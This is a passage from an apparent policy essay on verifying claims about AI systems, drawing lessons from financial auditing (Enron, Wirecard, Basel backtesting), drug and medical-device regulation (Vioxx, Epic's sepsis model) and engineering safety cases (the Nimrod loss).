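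### From a claim to an opinion

A listed company publishes accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm audits them. Shareholders see the totals but not the invoices and bank statements behind them. The auditor treats the accounts as a set of claims by management, called assertions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts assertions into five kinds. Suppose the triage company's accounts show £4 million in cash at one bank on 31 December:

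| Assertion | What it means for the cash | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The money was there on 31 December | The account is empty or invented |
| Completeness | The accounts include every bank account | The company left out an overdraft |
| Valuation | The amount is right | The company converted dollars at an old exchange rate |
| Rights and obligations | The money belongs to the company | The company is holding it for a customer |
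| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts describe it properly | A lender has frozen it, but the accounts list it as free to spend |

To test existence, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. She writes to the bank herself, using an address she has looked up independently, and asks for the balance and any restrictions on it.
2. The bank replies directly to her that the balance was £4.1 million.
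3. She compares this with the company's ledger, which shows £4 million. The company explains that it posted a £100,000 cheque on 30 December and the bank had not yet paid it.
4. She checks the January bank statement and finds that the bank paid the cheque on 5 January.

The second step matters most. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches her through someone else. Asking the finance director is never enough by itself. The auditor also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so ten screenshots from the company would not replace one letter from the bank.

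An auditor can fully check a bank balance, but not every invoice. She first decides how large an error must be to matter to a reasonable investor, a threshold called materiality. A common rule of thumb is 5 per cent of profit before tax, so for a company with a pre-tax profit of £10 million she might choose £500,000. She then takes a sample large enough to detect errors of about that size.

Suppose customers owe the company £20 million on thousands of invoices. The auditor can treat this as 20 million separate pounds, pick 120 of them at random, and check the invoices they belong to. A £50,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to be picked as a £1,000 one. If every invoice she checks is genuine and correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, on the share of the 20 million pounds that are false. That is £500,000, the amount she chose.

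This sample tests only for overstatement, so it can't reveal a debt the company never recorded. To test completeness, she has to start from outside records, such as suppliers' bills, and trace them into the accounts. She may also pick invoices that look suspicious, but the PCAOB doesn't let her project those results onto the rest.

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which auditors define as high but not absolute, partly because they work from samples and documents can be forged. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must investigate if something suggests that a document is false.

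### Testing bank models by results

Bank supervisors also check claims against results. A bank that trades shares and bonds must hold capital to absorb losses, and supervisors may let it use its own risk model to work out how much. Every day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the actual loss is larger, supervisors count a breach (officially an "exception").

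The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard that countries adopt through their own laws, sorts the results of 250 trading days into three zones. Up to four breaches is green, five to nine is amber (often called yellow), and ten or more is red. An accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches on average, but luck can push the number up or down. If each day is independent,

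*chance of exactly k breaches* = *C*(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

- *p* is the chance of a breach on any one day, which is 0.01 for an accurate model.
- *C*(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250.

An accurate model has an 89.2 per cent chance of zero to four breaches, which leaves a 10.8 per cent chance that it will have five or more and leave the green zone through bad luck. A model that covers only 98 per cent of days breaches twice as often as it should, but it still has a 43.9 per cent chance of staying in the green zone. The other figures below follow from the error rates in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

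| Share of days the model really covers | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Suppose 80 banks out of 100 have accurate models and 20 have models that cover 98 per cent. About 80 banks will fall in the green zone, and nine of those will have an inaccurate model. About 19 will fall in the amber zone, and about nine of those will have an accurate model. No single cut-off would avoid both kinds of mistake, which is why the Committee chose three zones.

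It also made the consequences gradual. To set its capital, the bank multiplies its model's measure of risk by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 after five breaches, by 1.92 after nine, and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. If the measure were €100 million, the bank would need €150 million of capital in the green zone and €200 million in the red zone. The hospital's agreement instead switches the triage model off at a single threshold, so chance in one patient's case could decide whether the model stays in use.

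Other parts of the rules limit the excuses a bank can make. If the bank can't produce a figure for some day, that day counts as a breach. The bank must compare its forecast with both its actual results and what it would have gained or lost if it had stopped trading the night before. Supervisors use whichever comparison gives more breaches. The bank must leave out fees, since steady fee income could hide a bad forecast.

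The test still has weaknesses. Losses often cluster in a crisis, when the days are not independent. Counting breaches also ignores their size, so a loss €1 over the forecast counts the same as one that ruins the bank. And results from a year of calm markets are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a crash.

### What the current American rules require

American regulators proposed new capital rules in March 2026. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), banks would use a standard formula for market risk by default, and could use their own models only with a supervisor's approval and only where the models were robust enough for each trading desk. The rules were still not final on 1 December, when Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a vote that month. Under the existing rules (Code of Federal Regulations,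 2014), banks count their breaches every quarter over the previous 250 business days.

Backtesting checks a model's forecasts. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on how banks should also examine the model itself, including its assumptions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still covers checks on a model's conceptual soundness and its results, but it sets no enforceable standards. One of the other agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, confirms in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that failing to follow the guidance will not, by itself, lead to supervisory criticism.

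The April guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The OCC covered these in November in a separate framework for its examiners. It suggests that examiners focus more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the framework covers keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's important actions, but creates no new requirements.

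A bank must hold more capital if its loss forecasts fail too often, but it may face no direct penalty for ignoring the guidance on examining its models. In Bovens's terms, the rules on forecasts provide much stronger accountability.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, reported large profits and manageable debts until 2001. It kept some debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. One of these, JEDI, had a supposedly independent investor called Chewco. For Enron to leave JEDI's debts out of its accounts, the accounting rules required Chewco to have outside money worth at least 3 per cent of Chewco's capital at real risk. Chewco appeared to meet this requirement, but under a side agreement, cash from JEDI secured more than half of that money.

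Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had accepted that JEDI was independent, and later told Congress that Enron had not disclosed the side agreement. The Powers report, written for Enron's board in 2002, still concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and had helped Enron with the accounting for some of the partnerships. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, removing almost $600 million of profit, and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

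People outside the audit had noticed problems earlier. In September 2000, the journalist Jonathan Weil questioned how energy traders calculated their profits. His article led the investor Jim Chanos to read Enron's public filings and bet against its shares. Inside the company, the vice-president Sherron Watkins warned the chairman in August 2001. Chanos had much less access than Andersen, but he would make money if he was right, whereas Andersen stood to lose a major client.

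Wirecard, a German payments company, made a simpler false claim that it had €1.9 billion in accounts managed by a trustee in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, for more than three years EY did not directly ask a Singapore bank about money that Wirecard said it held there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

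Reporters at the *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and from 2018 they had documents from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard's board then hired another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation, and KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the money existed. In June two Philippine banks said that documents showing they held the €1.9 billion were false, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

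The Wirecard fraud concerned whether cash existed, which is about as easy to check as any claim in a company's accounts. EY, Wirecard's auditor, called it an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors, and forged papers can fool a careful person. But the American auditing standard (which didn't govern EY's German audits) ranks the kind of evidence Wirecard supplied below evidence that the auditor gets directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

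An auditor at Enron would have had to discover a secret agreement, while Wirecard's auditor only had to insist on asking the bank. In both cases, journalists and investors could start from figures in the published accounts that looked wrong. If an AI company's inspectors publish only a short conclusion, outsiders have much less to examine.

### Why a weak audit can survive

Congress created the PCAOB after Enron's collapse to inspect auditors. In 2024 its inspectors found that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support at least part of its opinion. The figure was 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26 per cent to 20 per cent.

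Inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their difficulty or risk, so these figures don't show that 39 per cent of all audits are poor, let alone that 39 per cent of companies published false accounts. But in each deficient audit, the firm had told investors that it had enough evidence when it didn't. The investors could not have known this from the audit report, which would have read much the same either way.

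The accounting scholar Michael Power saw this as a general problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe directly how much assurance an audit has produced. Most companies are not frauds, so a careless audit usually turns out as well as a careful one.
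2. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, such as teaching or nursing, so they check whether the organisation has systems for controlling it.
3. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want. Some keep this paperwork apart from their real work, and others change the work to suit the paperwork.
4. The audit then reassures the public without telling it much about the work.
5. After a scandal, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits, so nobody questions the method.

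Power called audits "rituals of verification". The PCAOB's figures support the first step of his argument, since investors depended on a second inspector to learn which audits were weak. The triage company could also behave as he predicts, by writing a thick file of procedures and minutes for the inspectorate. An inspector who checked only that the file was complete would learn nothing about missed patients.

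His argument is weaker where someone can measure the result directly. The hospital's agreement requires a count of critical patients whom the model ranked too low, and good paperwork doesn't change that count. He also says less about whether a better-designed audit would work, which an experiment can test.

### An experiment with the inspectors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as listed companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts.

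Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of money from the plant.
- Independent engineers revisited some plants and repeated the measurements.
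- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The economists also sent engineers to plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The difference is therefore probably not due to the new system having more honest auditors.

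The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. The regulator tended to reserve severe penalties for extreme violations, so those plants were most at risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly.

The old system in Gujarat closely fits Power's description. Auditors visited, filled in forms and reassured the regulator with numbers that were often false. But auditors measuring the same kinds of plants produced useful information once their incentives changed, so audits don't have to become rituals.

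The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the 233 plants got all the changes at once. It also relied on a regulator that could punish plants and on a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. If METR judges that the risk from a model is low, a second team might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence without either team being dishonest.

### Who should pay the inspector

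A company that pays its auditor can replace her with someone more agreeable. It may never need to threaten this, because she knows her firm's income depends on being rehired. Rules can reduce the pressure, as American law has done since Enron by limiting the other services an audit firm can sell to a client it audits, but the client still pays for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between the two, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay. To supervise the auditors, they recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. (Their AI Assurance Levels tell readers how deep an audit went, but not whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient.)

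The Gujarat system suggests how this might work. AI companies could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator could appoint the auditors and pay them from it. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations are qualified to examine the most advanced models and some have commercial ties to the developers. Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests, and the auditors' fees could depend partly on how well the results agree.

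An inspector can also lose her independence without taking a company's money. If the company can end her access whenever it likes, she has a reason not to offend it. An evaluator whose reputation depends on working with leading AI companies may be as reluctant to offend them as one that depends on their fees. The fund would therefore need a rule that gives the inspector access whether or not the company liked her last report.

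### Where accounts differ from AI

Accountants have had a long time to agree on what their claims mean. Two auditors who disagree about a company's profit can consult the same detailed rules. The rules didn't stop Enron from designing its partnerships around a 3 per cent test, but they let investigators show afterwards that one of them, Chewco, had failed it. Brundage and colleagues write that standards for outside assessment of AI are still at an early stage, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published. A company that calls its model's risk "acceptable" may have no outside definition to meet.

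Accounts also refer to a fixed date, so a correct cash figure for 31 December is still correct when the auditor signs in March. But an AI model may change between the inspection and the report. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

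The largest difference is that other parties keep records that can be compared with a company's ledger. Its bank records the same cash, its customers the same debts, and its suppliers the same purchases. A company that invents a figure has to forge the other party's record too, or hope that nobody asks for it.

Some claims about AI can also be checked against records that outsiders keep. An emergency patient's death appears in public records that the triage company doesn't control, so an inspector can compare the model's log with them. She could also compare a developer's declared computing power with the records of its electricity supplier and the firms that sold it chips. But no outsider keeps a record of a model's objectives. If the company claims that its model has no hidden rule, the inspector can examine the model and question the staff, but she can't ask a third party to confirm the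 claim.

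## Medicine and whether results can stand in for mechanisms

Regulators approve drugs based on how many patients recover and how many die, even though nobody records what a drug does inside a patient's cells and often nobody knows. People who think tested performance is enough for AI often cite medicine as a precedent.

### A drug licence as a set of claims

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962 the company has had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The process runs roughly as follows:

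1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It gives the drug to a few people to find a safe dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
3. It runs larger trials in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The company states beforehand which outcome will count as success.
4. FDA staff examine the results, including patient records that the public never sees.
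5. The FDA approves a label that sets out the drug's use, its dose, who may take it and its known risks. The company may not advertise the drug for anything else, although doctors may prescribe it for other purposes.
6. After approval, the company must report serious side effects. The FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

Randomly choosing which patients get a drug makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If more people survive in the group that got the drug than luck would explain, the drug is probably the reason. A trial can therefore show that a drug works without showing how.

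Doctors treat mania with lithium even though they can't fully explain how it works. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that it had helped ten patients with mania. He had come across it while testing a mistaken theory that a toxin in the body caused the illness. The FDA approved lithium in 1970, and its American label still lists the mechanism as unknown. The drug's main danger is poisoning, because the effective dose is close to the toxic one, so doctors regularly measure how much lithium is in a patient's blood.

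Drug companies still use theories about mechanisms to decide what to test. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so a theory can't reliably take the place of a trial.

### A convincing mechanism that failed

People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The FDA had already approved two drugs that suppressed them, encainide and flecainide, for patients with certain irregular heartbeats.

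The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory. Researchers first tried drugs on each patient until they found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to either an active drug or a placebo. So the drugs had already done what the theory required in the patients whom the trial compared. Debra Echt and colleagues published these results in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

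| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. A doctor treating her own patients would probably not have noticed the problem, because their heart tracings improved and she would have expected some deaths after a heart attack.

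The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because they expect it to track what patients care about. The trial is a warning against trusting test scores as well as persuasive explanations. A diagnostic model's accuracy is also a surrogate, since patients benefit only if the diagnosis leads to better treatment.

### What licensing trials miss

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to relieve arthritis pain with less harm to the stomach than older drugs. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, and the FDA had seen no increase in heart attacks.

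In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Twenty patients on Vioxx and four on naproxen had heart attacks, but the published article left out three of the twenty. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

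The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after approval. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though the estimate depends on how large a risk they assumed.

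One reason for the delay is that heart attacks are common among older people. A few reports from individual doctors can be enough to expose a side effect that is otherwise very rare, but a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. In the bowel trial, the yearly rate of these events was 1.50 per 100 patients on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,500 patients in each group for a year.

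Errors by a triage model would be hard to notice for the same reason. If it gave slightly too many critical patients a low priority, the extra deaths would look like ordinary deaths in an emergency department.

### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

The philosopher Alex John London developed the argument from medicine described earlier. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for their lower accuracy. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal.

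Both sides can cite a well-known pneumonia study. Researchers compared several ways of predicting which patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But a readable program trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern and might lead doctors to send these patients home, so they decided not to use it.

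Critics of black boxes conclude that someone has to be able to read the model. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. His rule that regulators should approve a model only for tested tasks would have prevented the harm, provided somebody noticed that these were two different tasks, which people did in this case because they could read a model.

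Some ethicists object that doctors owe patients explanations. A patient who understands why she needs a treatment can weigh it against the alternatives, and may be more willing to put up with its side effects. On this view, lithium is a poor comparison. A doctor who prescribes it can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved, and judge whether her patient resembles the participants. When a black box recommends a treatment, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

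A defender can reply that a good validation study gives the doctor the same information about the model, including whom the researchers tested it on and how often it was right. That works for a model with one narrow task, such as detecting an eye disease, but less well for a system that chooses among hundreds of treatments, because the study may include very few patients for whom it chose the same treatment.

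Hatherley and colleagues add that a more accurate model may help patients less. People are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque, even if they have seen it perform well. For example, if a black box detects 90 out of 100 sick patients and doctors act on 60 per cent of its warnings, 54 patients get treatment. If a readable model detects 80 and doctors act on 80 per cent of its warnings, 64 patients get treatment.

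These figures are invented, and the black box would do better if doctors acted on 75 per cent of its warnings. A trial with real doctors using each model would show which works better. The example is therefore a stronger argument for measuring what happens to patients than for readability in itself. Patients also may not share the doctors' preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanations before accuracy in health care than in other fields.

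An explanation program might also persuade doctors to use a black box. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. A trial could test that claim too.

### A sepsis model in use before outsiders had tested it

Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that alerted hospitals to patients who might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that experts could have read, but it was a black box because Epic kept the formula secret.

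Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at ranking patients who develop sepsis above those who don't, where guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and measured a score of 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts during 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

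Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher alert level would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher level would also miss more cases. The score of 0.63 covers every possible alert level, so changing the level can't improve it.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had also identified sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic's claim may therefore have been true by its own definition, and it was specific enough to check, but it relied on the wrong measure of sepsis.

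Later tests gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites scores from outside evaluations that range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found a combined score of 0.65.

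Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

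| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, and its scores were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The independent test in 2021 had identified a real problem without access to the formula. But Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's predictions in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases means warning about only 42 per cent of all cases.

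By August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first. The 2026 study also wasn't designed to show whether the new model saves lives.

### What American rules require of medical AI

Epic could sell its first model without the kind of trial that a drug needs. American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA regulates other medical AI as devices, and most of these reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of approvals can rest on very little evidence about patients.

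*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and found them for 34 of the 1,357. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy or another surrogate. A program that measures the size of an organ on a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths, but this is unlikely to be true of nearly all 1,357 devices.

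Software also changes after approval. In 2022, Congress let companies ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI, the plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The triage company might get permission to retrain its model every year, as long as each new version missed no more than 1 in 100 critical patients on records that weren't used to train it. The company would need a new application before offering the model for children.

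Such a plan lets the regulator check a rule for making changes instead of checking every change, but the public still needs to know how devices perform once hospitals use them. Konrad and colleagues' figure for surveillance studies, 62 of 692 devices (9.0 per cent), comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). That review used the FDA's public summaries, which date from approval, so it would have missed any study that a company began later.

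A newer study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The share was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. Much of that gap may come from other differences between the devices. The researchers estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7 per cent chance if it had one, with widely overlapping ranges of uncertainty.

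AI devices seem to have fewer recalls than other devices that use the 510(k) route, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They may be safer, or people may not be noticing their failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that failures are being missed. It found many missing, vague or wrong entries in the FDA's database of reported problems. The database also has no information on whether a model's training data resembled the patients it now serves. As with Vioxx, a doctor is unlikely to report a missed case of sepsis as a software fault if she expects some patients to develop sepsis without warning anyway.

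### Which conditions software can meet

Doctors can rely on drugs that nobody fully understands because trials meet certain conditions. Software that keeps changing meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Drugs | Changing software |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides who gets the drug | A hospital can show alerts for some patients and hide them for others |
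| A fixed product | Every pill contains the same compound at the same dose | The company updates the model, and each hospital may adjust it |
| Outcomes that people can count | Deaths and heart attacks | Sometimes deaths, but often a diagnosis that the software itself may influence |

Random assignment is easier with software than with pills, and MetroHealth in Cleveland has tried it with Epic's first sepsis model. In 2022 Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a trial of 598 emergency patients there. Staff saw the model's warnings for about half of the patients, and a pharmacist also received them. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. So a model with poor accuracy at other hospitals may still have helped patients at this one, though the pharmacist's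 involvement may account for some of the benefit.

Outcomes can be hard to count accurately. The 2026 test of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, among other signs. An alert that prompted a doctor to order them could therefore make its own prediction look correct. The researchers acknowledge this problem, although sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched models. Deaths can't be miscounted in this way, which is one reason to prefer them as an outcome.

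The hardest problem to solve is that the product isn't fixed. All four health systems adjusted Epic's second version before using it, so the study can't show how well the model works without adjustment. Companies can keep a version unchanged for the length of a trial, but trials that count deaths are slow. Suppose 5 per cent of critical patients die, and a better triage model would reduce this to 4 per cent. A trial would need about 13,500 critical patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A hospital that sees 1,000 a year would take more than 13 years to reach that number. If the company updates its model every six months, the trial would need about 27 such hospitals to finish before the version being tested was replaced.

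## Engineering and whether separate claims add up to safety

Designers of aircraft and nuclear plants can't run a trial that counts deaths, and ordinary testing can't measure failures as rare as the ones they have to prevent. Regulators in several industries therefore ask for a safety case, which joins many smaller claims into one argument. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments. A company can find out whether its own safety case is defensible only by letting someone challenge it.

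### A safety case for the triage model

The hospital could build one in five steps:

1. It states a top claim, that version 3.2 is acceptably safe for advising nurses on adults who walk into this emergency department. The board takes "acceptably safe" to mean that the department overlooks no more than 1 critical patient in 1,000.
2. It divides the top claim into subclaims that someone can check separately.
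3. It attaches evidence to each subclaim.
4. It writes down the argument, which is the reason why the subclaims, if true, would make the top claim true.
5. It records every doubt that could undermine the case. Engineers call these defeaters. The hospital answers each one or admits that it can't.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model places no more than 1 in 100 critical patients in the two lowest levels | The six-month log of arrivals | Winter patients may differ from summer ones |
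| Nurses recheck everyone in those levels within 30 minutes | Time-stamped ward records | Busy staff may record a check they didn't do |
| Nurses who recheck critical patients recognise 9 out of 10 | An exercise with randomly chosen records of past critical patients | Nurses may take more care in an exercise |

The hospital argues that the department overlooks a critical patient only if the model ranks her too low and the nurse then misses her. It multiplies the two rates, 1/100 × 1/10, and gets 1 in 1,000, which meets the board's limit.

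Now suppose all three subclaims are true, but the patients the model misses mostly have unusual symptoms. Nurses find these patients difficult too, and recognise only 4 in 10 of those the model misses. The department then overlooks 1/100 × 6/10, or 6 critical patients in 1,000, which is six times the limit. The argument needs a further subclaim that the hospital never made, that nurses recognise 9 in 10 of the patients *whom the model missed*. An inspector who checked the three subclaims one at a time would pass them all. Checking the missing subclaim would also be slow, because in a hospital with 1,000 critical patients a year, the model would miss only about ten.

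Small doubts also add up in a long safety case. If a top claim depends on ten independent subclaims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that these can give implausible results, and no formula can account for a subclaim that nobody thought of.

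### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE had presented its work as finished when it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident (passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230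 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

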